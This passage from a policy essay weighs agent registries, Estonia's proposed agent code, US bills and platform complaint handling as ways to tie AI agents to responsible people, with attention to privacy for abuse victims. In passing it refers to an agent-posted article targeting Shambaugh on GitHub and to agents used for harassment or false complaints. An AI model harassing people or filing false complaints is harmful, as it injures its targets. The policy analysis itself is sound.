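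Agent registries are meant to solve this by linking agents to people in advance. In the scheme Hadfield and colleagues describe, a registry gives each agent a pseudonymous identifier, much like a licence plate. A shop or forum can see that someone is responsible for the agent without learning who. If the agent causes harm, the registry can disclose the person's name through due process of law. The scheme could start without new legislation, but registration would then be voluntary, as signing requests is now.

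Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November that would let people register a code for software acting on their behalf, Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia’s Code for AI*. The code is meant to distinguish the person from the agent and connect the agent's actions to a specific person, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) describes an October draft that would at first allow one agent per individual and none for companies. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, objected that registration doesn't make an agent secure without strong authentication. If a harasser took over somebody's poorly protected agent, the register would link the harassment to the agent's owner.

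American proposals rely more on incentives. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). Certified agents would be presumed to comply with the law unless opponents showed otherwise, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes a register modelled on company registration, with limited liability for those who join, which courts could remove in cases of abuse. Limited liability might persuade businesses to register, but it gives little incentive to someone who expects never to be caught.

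Sites could also treat unsigned agents more strictly. MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026) reports that the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, introduced in July, would require AI-powered web crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose. Such a law can work against a company with a reputation and assets, but someone who already intends to send threats is unlikely to worry about breaking a disclosure rule.

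Strict treatment would also hurt honest people who run their own agents. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, hopes that independent agents will help users find better deals and avoid manipulative web design. Platforms may have commercial reasons to refuse those agents and describe the refusal as security. Sites should at least offer a way in to agents that identify themselves before penalising agents for hiding. None of these proposals has a track record against harassment, so their effects are conjecture based on how they would work.

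### People who need to stay unnamed

Victims of targeting are among the people who would lose most from compulsory identification. Someone leaving an abusive partner may need an email account the partner doesn't know about, or a way to pay for a room without the purchase appearing on a joint bank statement. If they use an agent to look for a shelter, a lawyer and a new job, the agent's log will contain almost everything the partner would want to know.

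Flanagan (2026) warns in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that agents can reveal more than ordinary browsing, because their instructions include what the user wants and why. A flight search might show that a traveller has a medical condition and is going to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. Someone who uses an agent because of a disability might have to reveal the disability. The danger grows if services can link the same agent, or the same person's agents, across sites.

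Flanagan also points out that an agent can prove it has permission to do something without revealing who gave it. For example, a hotel needs to know that the agent may spend $100, but not that its user is fleeing someone. The pseudonymous identifiers that Hadfield and colleagues propose would preserve some of this privacy, especially if each service saw a different identifier. But the registry would still hold the user's name, and an abusive partner who works for the police might be able to get it.

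Requiring a court order before disclosure reduces that risk but makes the remedy slow and expensive for a victim. The attacker's name would come too late to stop a posted home address from spreading, though it may still help the victim get a restraining order or prevent a second attack.

Platforms can respond to urgent complaints without identifying anyone. GitHub could have hidden the article about Shambaugh while it reviewed a complaint, and kept a copy as evidence, without knowing who ran the agent. Harassers can also file false complaints, perhaps with an agent's help, so a platform would need to let the author reply before it removed anything permanently. It could contact the author through the account, so a pseudonymous author targeted by a false complaint would not have to give a name.
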